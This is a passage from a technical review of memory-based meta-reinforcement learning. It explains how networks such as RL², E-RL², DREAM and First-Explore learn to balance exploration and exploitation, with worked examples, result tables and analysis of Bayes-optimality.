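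The equation contains no bonus for curiosity. Information has value only through V_{m−1}(s′, b′), so the best policy explores only when doing so increases the expected total reward over the rest of the trial. In a variation on the earlier choice between a safe and an unknown option, one arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The other gives 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and otherwise gives nothing. Its expected reward is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. With three pulls left, trying the uncertain arm gives an expected total of 1.78, against 1.80 for pulling only the safe arm. With four pulls left, it gives 2.43 against 2.40, so the best policy first tries the uncertain arm only if at least four pulls remain. In a four-pull trial, it tries the arm once, pulls it again after a success, and switches permanently to the safe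 arm after a failure.

Solving backward works here because there are few possible tallies. But five uncertain arms and 10 pulls allow 92,378 tallies by the end, and 50 arms and 500 pulls allow more than 10^110. Meta-training avoids the calculation because nobody has to compute the belief update.

The equivalence with minimizing *regret*, which the first section stated, takes one line to show. Let G\*(M) be the expected return of the best policy that knows the task M from the start, and G_π(M) that of a policy π that does not. Then

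$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[G^*(M)-G_\pi(M)\big]=\mathbb{E}_M\big[G^*(M)\big]-J_{\text{trial}}(\pi).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so a policy that maximizes trial return also minimizes average regret. If returns are discounted, both must use the same discount. The minimum regret is usually above zero. For example, if exactly one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, a player who knows the better arm collects 10 in ten pulls, while one who doesn't can expect 9.5 at best because the first pull is a guess. A policy can also minimize average regret and still do badly in a rare task, since a loss there has little effect on the average.

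The average return also doesn't reflect how widely returns vary. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that a Bayes-optimal agent is *risk-neutral*, because it considers only expected return, and *ambiguity-neutral*, because it acts in an unfamiliar situation as though it knew the odds. People are not consistently risk-neutral or ambiguity-neutral. Making a trained agent cautious about what it doesn't know requires changing the training procedure, and the paper proposes such a change.

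### The 2016 experiments: bandits, random tasks and mazes

The founding experiments are ten years old and used very small networks. On bandits, Duan and colleagues used 256 recurrent units and Wang and colleagues used 48. The scores are now only of historical interest, but the tasks are simple enough to compare the networks with strategies mathematicians had already worked out.

Duan and colleagues drew each arm's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and trained networks for 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. They then averaged the total reward over 1,000 new problems. Among the rivals were four well-known rules:

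- *Greedy* pulls the arm with the best record so far.
- *UCB1* adds a bonus to each arm's average that is larger for arms with few pulls.
- *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible payout probability for each arm from the current belief and pulls the arm that comes out highest.
- The *Gittins index* assigns each arm a number that depends only on that arm's own record, and the player pulls the arm with the highest number.

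| Arms, pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10, 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50, 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5, 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50, 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The first row is weak evidence because the greedy rule, which never explores on purpose, scores 6.6, the same as the Gittins index and just below RL² and UCB1 at 6.7. The rows with 100 pulls are stronger evidence, since the greedy rule trails there by six or seven points. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, Thompson sampling does even worse than the greedy rule. It keeps testing arms that it would have no time to exploit, whereas RL² learned how long its trials last.

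RL² can beat the Gittins index, even though people often call the index optimal. Duan and colleagues correctly describe it as Bayes-optimal for an endless series of pulls with discounting, while Wang and colleagues describe it as Bayes-optimal for a finite series. In a trial with a fixed end, the index is a very good rule but not necessarily the best, and Duan and colleagues could compute it only approximately.

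On the largest problem, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² falls clearly short of the Gittins index, covering about 88 percent of the distance between random play and the index. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same network architecture to imitate the index's choices, and the trained network matched the index's performance. Since a network of this size can represent a good enough strategy, they concluded that there was room for a better outer-loop algorithm.

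The imitation check leaves another explanation open, however. The network was trained with a discount of 0.99 per pull, so at the start of a 500-pull trial, the last reward counts for less than 1 percent of its value. The table adds up undiscounted rewards. The best policy for the discounted objective should settle on an arm sooner than a 500-pull trial warrants. Imitation removes both the reinforcement learning algorithm and its discount, so the check cannot show whether the optimizer was weak or the objective undervalued late rewards.

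Bandits have no states to move between, so Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, drawing the transition probabilities and average rewards at random. Each episode lasted 10 steps and began in the same state. Over trials of 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2, while the best hand-designed method earned 150.2. Over 50 episodes, its lead was slightly smaller, at 936.1 to 930.7. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than four of the hand-designed methods. The best of these, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling, earned 1,973.9.

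The researchers' explanation of the early lead fits the theory. Ten episodes give the agent 100 steps in a task with 50 state-action pairs, an average of two visits to each. That is far too few to learn the whole task, so a sensible agent soon starts to exploit the little it knows. The rival methods come from a literature mostly concerned with long runs. Duan and colleagues suggest that the later deficit arises because longer trials make the outer loop's learning problem harder.

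The third test used the maze from the first section. In testing, the agent also faced larger 9-by-9 mazes and stayed in each maze for up to five episodes, compared with two in training.

| Episode | Small maze: steps to target | Small maze: success | Large maze: steps to target | Large maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
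| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

The step counts cover successful runs only. In the small mazes, the second run was about 13 steps shorter than the first, so the agent carried useful information across the reset. But in about 8 percent of the small mazes and 29 percent of the large ones, the second run took longer. Duan and colleagues show examples in which the agent finds the target, is reset to a starting position, and searches again as if it had never found it.

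The trained agent slowed down after the second episode, to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps per episode, though these later episodes were still shorter than the first. A Bayes-optimal agent would have no reason to slow down, since it could only have gained information. One likely reason the trained agent slowed down is that every training trial ended after two episodes, so training never rewarded the network for remembering the target's location in a third.

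All these maze figures come from the best training run. Results varied greatly with the random initial weights, and the typical run was worse.

### Paying for information

The maze result is weaker evidence of deliberate exploration than it seems. Finding the target earns a reward of +1 even in the first episode, so an agent trained on episode return would search for it too. The drop from 52 to 39 steps shows that the network carries information from one episode to the next, but not that it gives up immediate reward to gain information.

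Wang and colleagues built a bandit that tests this. It has eleven arms and allows five pulls. Nine arms give a reward of 1, and one target arm, which changes from trial to trial, gives 5. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount encodes which arm is the target, so a reward of 0.2 points to arm 2. On the first pull, each of the other ten arms gives 1.4 on average, while the informative arm gives 0.55. A policy that maximizes the reward of a single pull should therefore never choose the informative arm.

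Over five pulls, however, it is better to start with the informative arm. Reading the code first and then pulling the target four times earns 20.55 on average, while searching among the ten ordinary arms and staying with the target once it turns up earns 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and the target from then on. Thompson sampling never does this, even with the correct prior, because it pulls an arm only if that arm might be the best one, and the informative arm never is. If each pull counts as an episode, in Duan's sense, this is the clearest case among the 2016 results of a policy that accepts a lower reward in one episode to earn more in later ones.

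In Wang and colleagues' other bandit experiments, the learned strategy closely fit the training tasks. With two independent arms and 100 pulls, the network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins index. These curves average the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings, so an ordinary run would look worse. Wang and colleagues then linked the arms, so that one paid with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and each pull gave information about both. On these linked arms, networks trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. On independent arms, the networks trained on linked arms did worse.

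This is how a Bayesian agent with the wrong prior would behave. If it is convinced that one arm pays out often when the other rarely does, it will take three failures on the left arm as evidence that the right arm is good. The network's only source for a prior is the training distribution. Some mismatches between training and test did little harm. Training on pairs with payout probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 transferred well to 0.4 and 0.6, which are harder to tell apart, but training on the harder pairs transferred poorly to the easier ones. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the harder problem is difficult to learn from.

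The belief account also explains why performance fell to chance without the reward input, even on the easiest linked bandit. Only reward distinguishes one bandit from another, so without it the belief never changes.

In a further experiment, the payout probabilities drifted slowly in some trials and quickly in others, and the network received no signal of which kind it was in. A good player should discount old results faster when the probabilities change quickly. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard model of learning to the network's choices and found a higher learning rate in the fast-drifting trials. The network also had lower regret than a learner with the best fixed rate. Its weights were frozen throughout, so the change in learning rate came from its memory dynamics.

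The *two-step task* comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to distinguish *model-free* from *model-based* decisions. A model-free learner repeats actions that were followed by reward, while a model-based learner reasons about how the environment works. From a first state, action 1 usually leads to state A and action 2 usually leads to state B, each with probability 0.75. One of these two states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the state with the higher probability changes from trial to trial. Suppose a player takes action 2, lands in A, the less likely outcome, and receives a reward. A model-free learner would repeat action 2, while a model-based learner would switch to action 1 because it is more likely to lead to A.

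The network switched, even though it was trained with a model-free algorithm. Wang and colleagues call this surprising but note, citing work by Akam and others, that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation in the right way. They suspect their network does this.

A calculation supports their suspicion. Within a trial, the network only has to infer whether A or B is the good state. One reward in A raises the probability that A is good from 0.5 to 0.9, after which action 1 earns a reward with probability 0.66 and action 2 with probability 0.34. A network will pass the test without planning at the moment of choice if its memory tracks the probability that A is good and its weights link a high value to action 1. The weights can store the transition probabilities because these never change between trials.

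Their last new experiment put Harlow's object-choice task on a simulated screen. The network had to direct its gaze to a cross and then to one of two pictures, one worth +1 and the other −1. The pictures stayed the same for up to ten choices but swapped sides at random. The test pictures had never appeared in training. The first choice has to be a guess, so the best expected score from ten choices is 9. From the second choice on, the successful networks always picked the rewarded picture, whichever one they had tried first.

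Even with the best settings, only 43 percent of the random starts reached the ceiling with a two-layer recurrent network, and 26 percent with a single layer. Every run had the same objective, so the objective alone does not determine what a run learns.

### Do trained networks match the Bayes-optimal policy?

The 2016 papers compared scores. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, supplied a theory of why the scores should be high. The argument is easiest to see for prediction. A network reads a sequence from an unknown source and states a probability q(x) for each possible next symbol x. Its loss is −log q(x) for the symbol that actually comes. Given a history h, the expected loss is

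$$-\sum_x P(x\mid h)\,\log q(x),\qquad P(x\mid h)=\sum_M b(M)\,P_M(x),$$

and it is smallest when q(x) equals P(x | h). That is the Bayesian prediction, the average over all sources weighted by the current belief in each. Nobody has to tell the network about sources or beliefs, because reducing the loss on samples pushes it toward this answer. For a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, a network that has seen two heads and one tail should give heads a probability of 3/5. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls the result *amortized* Bayesian inference: training produces a function that behaves as if it inferred the source afresh each time.

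The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes average trial return over the task distribution, and meta-training estimates this same average from samples. A network that fully optimizes the objective therefore makes Bayes-optimal decisions. Ortega and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the network's memory works as a state machine that tracks the sufficient statistics.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both claims on 14 small problems with known solutions. Ten were prediction problems, such as guessing the next toss of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each trial lasted 20 steps. For each problem, they trained ten recurrent networks from different starting weights and compared them with the Bayesian solution over 500 trials.

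The networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. For prediction tasks, the study measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For bandits, it measured only the difference in reward, since several policies can be equally good. A small difference means that the network loses little reward, but it may still choose different arms. The bandit benchmark also came from Gittins indices, which are not strictly guaranteed to be optimal for a trial that stops after 20 pulls, so the benchmark may fall slightly short of the optimum.

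Checkpoints showed that the ten networks behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. They improved on different parts of the trial at different points in training. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues cut backpropagation into chunks of five steps, a quarter of a trial. The networks still came close to the optimum, so a network trained with truncated gradients can learn to carry information beyond a single chunk, at least in problems this small.

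To compare the agents' internal states, they used the concept of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second has a counterpart in the first that gives the same outputs, and the counterparts follow one another in the same order. They trained a separate small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs.

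The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian agent well, probably because they store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both contain two heads and one tail, so they lead a Bayesian agent to the same state. A recurrent network may represent them with two different states, and then no translation can map the single Bayesian state to both. Training does not push the network to merge the two states, because the extra detail does not reduce reward.

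A control experiment limits what the translation of states can prove on its own, because even untrained networks often had states that translated well into Bayesian ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different state, so a translator can recover the tally from that state. The stronger evidence is that, after training, the translated states also give the right outputs. "Bayes-optimal" describes what a network computes and how it acts, and does not imply that the network has an explicit prior or wants to learn.

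### Evidence from a network that knows the answer

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, examined the memory in a different way. If the hidden state carries only a belief about the task across a reset, then an agent that is told which task it is in should not need to carry anything. They built such an agent, called RL¹, clearing its hidden state after every episode and telling it the task at every step from the second episode on.

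Alver and Precup compared this agent with RL² in two environments, each with two tasks. The first was the bandit in which exactly one of two arms gives a reward, with trials of ten pulls. Both agents guessed once and then stayed with the right arm, for an average return of 9.5. The second was a corridor with the goal at either the left or the right end, and trials of two episodes. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second, taking 15.5 steps on average. They conclude that the activity of the recurrent network serves as a belief state.

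The result is consistent with that conclusion, but these tasks are too easy to establish it. The agent can identify the task with certainty after one pull or one walk to the goal. After the first episode, its memory has to hold only one yes-or-no fact, so a network that just recorded where the reward was would behave the same way. A belief in the full sense has to represent degrees of uncertainty. The experiments by Mikulik and colleagues test this much better, because some uncertainty about a coin's bias remains even after 20 tosses.

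In both environments, the agent's first guess also provides information without reducing its return. In the eleven-arm bandit, RL² has to find the target, so it should begin with the informative arm and earn 20.55. RL¹ would learn the target after the first pull whichever arm it chose, so it should begin with an ordinary arm and earn 21.4. Knowing the task can replace the information that memory holds after exploration, but not the incentive to explore.

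### Where the match fails

The theory requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that finds it. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that one or both conditions may not hold in complex tasks, and that the kind of suboptimal policy this produces needs further study.

They examined the first requirement by replacing the recurrent network with a feedforward one that saw only the last few steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. Lengthening the window to cover the whole trial restored performance almost completely in some problems, but in others the scores levelled off below those of the recurrent network. There, the feedforward networks had access to the entire history but did not learn to use it fully. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* did find that trained networks can match two general-purpose Bayesian predictors on sequences whose statistics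 change. But that work concerns prediction, where the network's outputs don't affect the data it receives and no exploration is necessary.

Training failed to find the optimum in several of the 2016 experiments, including the bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the longer random tasks, and more than half of the runs on the picture task. The exact optimal score is known for certain only for the picture task, so the shortfalls on the other tasks are estimates.

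Alver and Precup collect further failures from the literature and attribute them all to the belief. An RL² agent that had learned to steer a simulated four-legged robot forwards could not steer it backwards. On Alchemy, a benchmark in which the agent must work out hidden rules for combining potions and stones, a similar agent did about as well as random play unless it was told the identity of the task during training. RL² also did poorly on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, even in the simplest test mode.

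The robot's failure is the easiest to explain. If the training distribution gives a task zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' rule. A perfectly trained policy would fail in the same way, so this is not evidence against Bayes-optimality. In Alchemy, by contrast, the trained agent performed far worse than a Bayesian agent could, even on the tasks it had trained on.

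Sparse rewards also make the outer loop's job harder. An untrained agent rarely reaches a goal, so the training algorithm rarely gets a reward signal it can use to strengthen any behavior, including remembering where the agent has already looked. Alver and Precup go further and argue that without immediate reward the agent cannot update its belief, but a missing reward is also an observation. In their own corridor, an agent that reaches the left end and receives nothing can infer by Bayes' rule that the goal is on the right.

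## Which episodes' rewards should count?

RL² trains on the reward of every episode in a trial. A designer can instead count only the rewards from later episodes. This choice determines how much reward an agent can give up while it explores, and it affects how easily the agent learns to explore during training.

### A family of objectives

Beck and colleagues put the options into one formula. For a trial of H episodes, numbered from 0, let G(τ_i) be the discounted return of episode i. The objective is

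$$J_K(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=K}^{H-1}G(\tau_i)\right].$$

K is the *shot*, the number of exploration episodes at the start of the trial whose rewards don't count. If K = 0, all episodes count, and if K = H − 1, only the last one does. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) calls these cases cumulative-reward and final-episode-reward meta-reinforcement learning.

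A small change to the earlier two-option example shows what each choice ignores. The safe option still gives 0.6. The unknown option now gives either 1 or −10 with equal probability, and its reward stays the same for the whole trial, so its expected reward on the first try is −4.5. The trial has three episodes. The table shows the expected return of four plans, with the best value in each column in bold.

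| Plan | Expected reward in each episode | All count (K = 0) | Last two count (K = 1) | Only the last counts (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe throughout | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | **1.8** | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| unknown, then the better option | −4.5, 0.8, 0.8 | −2.9 | **1.6** | **0.8** |
| safe, unknown, then the better option | 0.6, −4.5, 0.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 | **0.8** |
| unknown twice, then the better option | −4.5, −4.5, 0.8 | −8.2 | −3.7 | **0.8** |

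If all episodes count, the agent should not try the unknown option. Trying it would increase the total reward only in a trial of at least 27 episodes, when the gain of 0.2 per later episode outweighs the initial loss. This objective counts every loss, but not the value that information would have after the trial ends.

With one free episode, the agent should try the unknown option immediately, however large the possible loss. The 1.6 in the table would stay the same even if the penalty for a failure were a million. The agent still has a reason to learn quickly, because a failure in the second episode would count.

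If only the last episode's reward counts, three plans tie, including one that chooses the unknown option again after it has given −10. The agent only needs to know the better option by the last episode, so this objective doesn't reward finishing the exploration early or avoiding a second −10.

Beck and colleagues note that a free exploration period allows more risk-taking but wastes training resources when a risk goes wrong. In a simulator, that may be the only harm. But a policy that has learned to ignore rewards in its first K episodes will keep doing so after training, when it may be controlling a robot in somebody's kitchen. Mistakes in the early episodes therefore have to be acceptable where the policy will be used, even if they are harmless in training.

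### E-RL² and E-MAML

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* introduced a version of RL² with free exploration, called E-RL². In each task, the agent runs some exploration episodes and some exploitation episodes. The network receives the rewards of all of them as inputs, so it can learn from them within the trial. But when the program computes returns for the policy gradient, it sets the exploration rewards to zero:

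$$R_t=\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{\,j}\,r_j\,\chi_j,\qquad \chi_j=\begin{cases}0&\text{in an exploration episode}\\1&\text{in an exploitation episode.}\end{cases}$$

An exploration action gets no credit for the reward it earns immediately, but it does get credit for exploitation rewards later in the trial. The method needs the later credit because, if the code also cut returns at every reset, all exploration actions would have a return of zero, and training could not use their returns to favor one over another.

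E-MAML, the paper's correction of MAML, looks similar to E-RL² but solves a different problem. MAML's objective already excluded the rewards of early episodes, but its gradient didn't credit those episodes for the return after the update. E-MAML adds that credit and leaves the objective unchanged. Ordinary RL² already credits early actions with later rewards, so E-RL² changes the objective instead. The paper describes E-RL² as "less principled".

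The researchers compared the four methods in *Krazy World*, a grid world they built to make exploration necessary. Some squares give a reward of +1. Others kill the agent, block its path, teleport it, make it slide or refill its energy. The colours of the squares and the effects of the controls change from task to task, and the agent sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. In testing, the recurrent agents explored for three episodes and were scored on the fourth and fifth.

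E-RL² reached the best final score, overtaking E-MAML after about 14 million steps. MAML's final score was close to E-MAML's, but it took much longer to get there. RL² did poorly, and its results varied greatly. The researchers saw its agent consistently find one goal square and then stop exploring, even though reaching a goal doesn't end the episode and a world can contain several goals.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The test ignored rewards from the first three episodes, just as E-RL² does in training, while RL² had trained to earn reward in those episodes too. Some squares also kill the agent and end the episode, so exploring can reduce the reward RL² is trained to maximize. The experiment doesn't show whether more exploration would have raised the total return over all five episodes, so RL² may have been right to stop exploring, given its objective.

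In mazes of 20 by 20 squares, the two recurrent methods, RL² and E-RL², beat MAML and E-MAML, which the researchers attributed to memory mattering more in these mazes. E-RL² solved many of the mazes, RL² and E-MAML occasionally solved one, and MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls.

### Learning to explore and to exploit together

Setting exploration rewards to zero removes a penalty for exploring, but it doesn't create a reason to explore. In the original two-option example, a failure gives 0 rather than −10. If both episodes count, a policy that otherwise plays safe gains from trying the unknown option only if it repeats a success more than half the time. If only the second episode counts, any chance of repeating a success is enough. But a policy that never repeats a success still has no incentive to explore or to avoid exploring, so training can teach it to look for information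 only after it happens to use information well.

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in learning to explore and exploit. A robot cook has an incentive to search for ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them.

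Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial of two episodes, each a single choice among A actions. In the exploration episode, one action reveals which task the agent is in. In the exploitation episode, a different action earns the reward in each task. A simple version of RL² values the revealing action by the reward the agent later earns. This reward is low early in training, because the agent hasn't yet learned how to use what the action reveals. The agent therefore takes the revealing action only when it acts at random, roughly once in A/ε episodes if ε is the probability of a random action. It also has to learn a separate response for each task the action might reveal, whereas an uninformative action always leaves it in the same situation. RL² does eventually find the solution, but Liu and colleagues prove that, in a more general version of the example, it needs more samples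 than their own method by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

### DREAM: training exploration on information

That method, DREAM, gives exploration a training signal that doesn't depend on how well the agent exploits. It requires a unique label for each training task, which the agent doesn't get in testing. Training has two parts, which run side by side:

1. An encoder turns the label into a code z, and an exploitation policy learns to solve the task given z. It doesn't have to wait for good exploration, since the label already identifies the task. A penalty on the amount of information in z leads the encoder to drop details that don't help to earn reward, such as the colour of the walls.
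2. An exploration policy learns to collect experience from which a decoder q can recover z. Its reward at each step is

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t})-c.$$

This is how much the step improves the decoder's guess, minus a small penalty c for taking time. In a new task, the decoder's guess replaces the encoder's code. Liu and colleagues prove that the two parts together can match the return of an agent that knows the task from the start, if the networks are flexible enough, there are enough training tasks, and the exploration episode is long enough to reveal everything relevant.

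One test of DREAM and E-RL² uses a grid with four coloured buses, each going near a different possible goal. The destinations change from task to task, and the agent has one episode to explore and one to reach a goal. DREAM learned to ride all the useful buses, or to consult a map if the grid had one, and achieved the optimal return. E-RL² earned only as much as an agent that doesn't explore, because it walked to the goal. In a cooking task, E-RL² looked into the fridges only some of the time, and its return was 3.8 times lower than DREAM's. In a 3D scene where a sign names the colour of the object to collect, only DREAM learned to read the sign. The end-to-end methods avoided all the objects, since a wrong one gave a reward of −1.

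Unlike E-RL², DREAM had task labels in training. But IMPORT, another method in the comparison, also used them and still failed to explore the buses, so the labels alone don't explain the difference. Each average comes from only three training runs, however. E-RL²'s good results in Krazy World also fit with this. In that environment, an agent both explores and collects reward by walking around, so it gets some practice at one while doing the other, whereas riding every bus in turn is useful only for exploring.

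As in E-RL², losses don't count against DREAM's exploration policy. In the example with the −10, the policy would try the unknown option because the result identifies the task, and the −10 would matter only as evidence of which task it is.

### First-Explore: two policies, combined after training

Norman and Clune consider the harder case, in which the early rewards count. They argue that training on total return gets stuck when exploring lowers immediate reward and increases later reward only if the agent then exploits reliably. Early in training, the agent hasn't learned to exploit reliably, so exploring lowers its total return and it learns to avoid exploring.

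Their *Ray Maze* is a numerical example. The maze has three goal locations, and each gives +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The agent can't tell them apart by sight and can visit only one per episode. Visiting a new location with m episodes left is worth −0.4 + 0.3m, because the agent loses 0.4 on average on the first visit and, if the location turns out to be good, can return m times for +1 each. In a trial of four episodes, the first visit is worth 0.5. If that location turns out to be bad, trying another in the second episode is worth 0.2, but by the third episode a new location is worth −0.1. The best possible expected return is therefore 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64.

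These values assume that the agent always finds its way back. If it succeeds only with probability u, and otherwise collects nothing, the first visit is worth −0.4 + 0.9u. That is negative until u exceeds 0.44, and an agent with random weights in an unfamiliar maze succeeds far less often. RL² learned to turn on the spot without ever reaching a goal, and its return was zero in all five training runs.

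First-Explore trains an exploration policy and an exploitation policy, and only the returns of exploitation episodes determine which episodes the policies learn to imitate. The two policies share a transformer and differ only in the last layer. In each training task, exploration and exploitation episodes alternate. The exploitation policy plays each of its episodes with all the exploration episodes so far in its context, and its episode is then removed from the context. If that episode's return at least equals the best so far in the task, the exploitation policy learns to imitate it. If the return is strictly higher, the exploration policy also learns to imitate the exploration episode just before it.

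After the agent has learned both to explore and to exploit, the program tests different values of k on new tasks, with the agent exploring for k episodes and exploiting for the rest. The program keeps the k with the highest total return, so total return counts only at this stage.

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with RL² and two later methods, VariBAD and HyperX. VariBAD explicitly estimates which task the agent is in, and HyperX adds a bonus for novel states that fades out during training. Two of the environments have a version in which exploring doesn't reduce immediate reward. In the bandit, one arm gives a known reward and the other nine average zero across tasks. In the treasure rooms, the agent walks over a grid with eight hidden objects, some of which may have negative values.

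| Environment | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, known arm gives 0.5 | 56.1 | | | 127.7 |
| Bandit, known arm gives 0 | 117.9 | | | 128.4 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Ray Maze | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

(The bandit rows omit VariBAD and HyperX, which did badly even in the easy version.)

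The most informative comparison is between the two bandit rows. Raising the known arm's reward from 0 to 0.5 cut RL²'s total by more than half, even though the change can't reduce the reward from any sequence of pulls. In four of its five runs, RL² learned to pull the known arm 100 times, for a total of exactly 50. Discounting probably doesn't explain this, because even with a discount of 0.95 per pull, trying each of the other arms once would give up about 3.7 in discounted reward and gain roughly 9.

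Norman and Clune's claim that the older methods fail however long they train is too strong as a general claim. Their evidence comes mainly from the treasure rooms, where RL² and VariBAD settled almost immediately on standing still, and ten times more training didn't help HyperX. But the fifth RL² run on the bandit did somewhat better than the known arm, and in the eleven-arm bandit of Wang's group, a network trained on total return learned to give up reward on its first pull to find out where the target was. Whether a run learns to explore seems to depend on how much reward the agent loses by exploring and how likely it is, by chance, to use what it finds.

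Norman and Clune's other claim, that nobody had recognized the problem before, holds only for the case where early rewards count. Liu and colleagues had already described the circular dependence between the two skills. Norman and Clune add that when exploring lowers reward in the early episodes, the agent is actively deterred from exploring rather than merely lacking an incentive to do it. They also object, reasonably, to both earlier remedies. DREAM depends on task labels, which makes it hard to use if every training task is new. E-RL² fixes in advance the number of episodes whose rewards don't count, although hard tasks may need more of them than easy ones, and it still has to work out which exploration episode led to a later success.

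First-Explore trains each exploration episode only on the exploitation episode right after it, so it doesn't learn to plan a search over several episodes. Norman and Clune point out that it can also be unsafe. Negative rewards barely affect the exploration policy, so a robot chef trying out a new recipe might explore mistakes that endanger people. Choosing k by total return can shorten the exploration without making it more careful.

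One suggestion is to add a safety penalty to the exploration policy. This would count harm in the early episodes without counting ordinary reward that the agent gives up. In the three-episode example with one free episode, trying the unknown option gains 0.4 in the later episodes, and the expected harm is 5. A penalty of a tenth of the harm, or 0.5, would therefore be enough to keep the agent away from it. However, the designer would have to specify in advance what counts as harm.

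### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) propose that an agent trained only to maximize reward will explore if its environment has recurring structure, the agent has memory, and training credits actions for rewards that come much later. In their experiments, exploration disappeared when they removed the structure or the memory. Norman and Clune's easy bandit supports this view, since RL² explored well there without a special incentive. The hard version of that bandit shows that the three conditions don't guarantee success when exploring initially lowers reward.

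Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, score a policy by the expected best return out of M tries rather than by the sum of returns. This can reward exploration even if the agent remembers nothing between tries. Suppose a safe option pays 0.6, and an unknown option pays either 1 or 0 with equal probability, with the same payoff on both of two tries. Choosing the safe option twice gives a best result of 0.6, while choosing each option once gives 0.8 on average. A policy that can't coordinate its tries does best by choosing the unknown option with probability 0.4. But losses on the other tries don't lower the maximum. If the unknown option failed and paid −10 while the other try was safe, the score would still be 0.6.

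The idea behind E-RL² has also been applied to language models. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer a question several times in a row using a search engine. By default the rewards for all the answers count, but an optional setting gives chosen early episodes a weight of zero while leaving their text in the context. They report that this setting helped on ASearcher, a dataset whose questions take several rounds of searching. Exploring without penalty suits this task because a wrong first answer does no harm if the user sees only the last one.

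*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaBFM, a method that lets the user adjust the balance between exploring and exploiting after training. MetaBFM adds a bonus for new states and for experience that its model of the environment predicted badly. The bonus shrinks during a trial as the agent learns about the environment. Training varies the weight on the bonus and gives the value network the current weight as an input, so the same agent can lean toward exploring or exploiting at test time. Since the bonus doesn't depend on later reward, an agent can learn to explore before it can exploit. MetaBFM shares a drawback that Liu and colleagues had found in earlier methods of this kind, which is that an agent that explores to predict its environment better may spend its time on details irrelevant to the task.

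## Does the learned behaviour hold with larger networks, longer trials and new tasks?

The small networks used in 2016 did well in short trials but often fell behind hand-designed methods in long ones. This may be partly because of how recurrent networks store information. Later researchers gave their agents a different kind of memory and trained much larger networks on far more varied tasks.

### Why transformers replaced the hidden state

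A recurrent network's hidden state has a fixed size, so in a long enough trial the network has to overwrite or blend old information to store anything new. Duan et al. used 256 recurrent units in their bandit network whether a trial lasted 10 pulls or 500.

Long sequences also make training unstable. The derivative that links a reward to a computation t steps earlier is roughly a product of t factors. If each factor is 0.95, the product after 500 steps is about 7 × 10⁻¹², and the reward has almost no influence on what the network learns to store at the earlier step. If each factor is 1.05, the product is about 4 × 10¹⁰, and a single update can ruin the weights. The gates in an LSTM keep the factors closer to 1, but the problem still appears in longer sequences.

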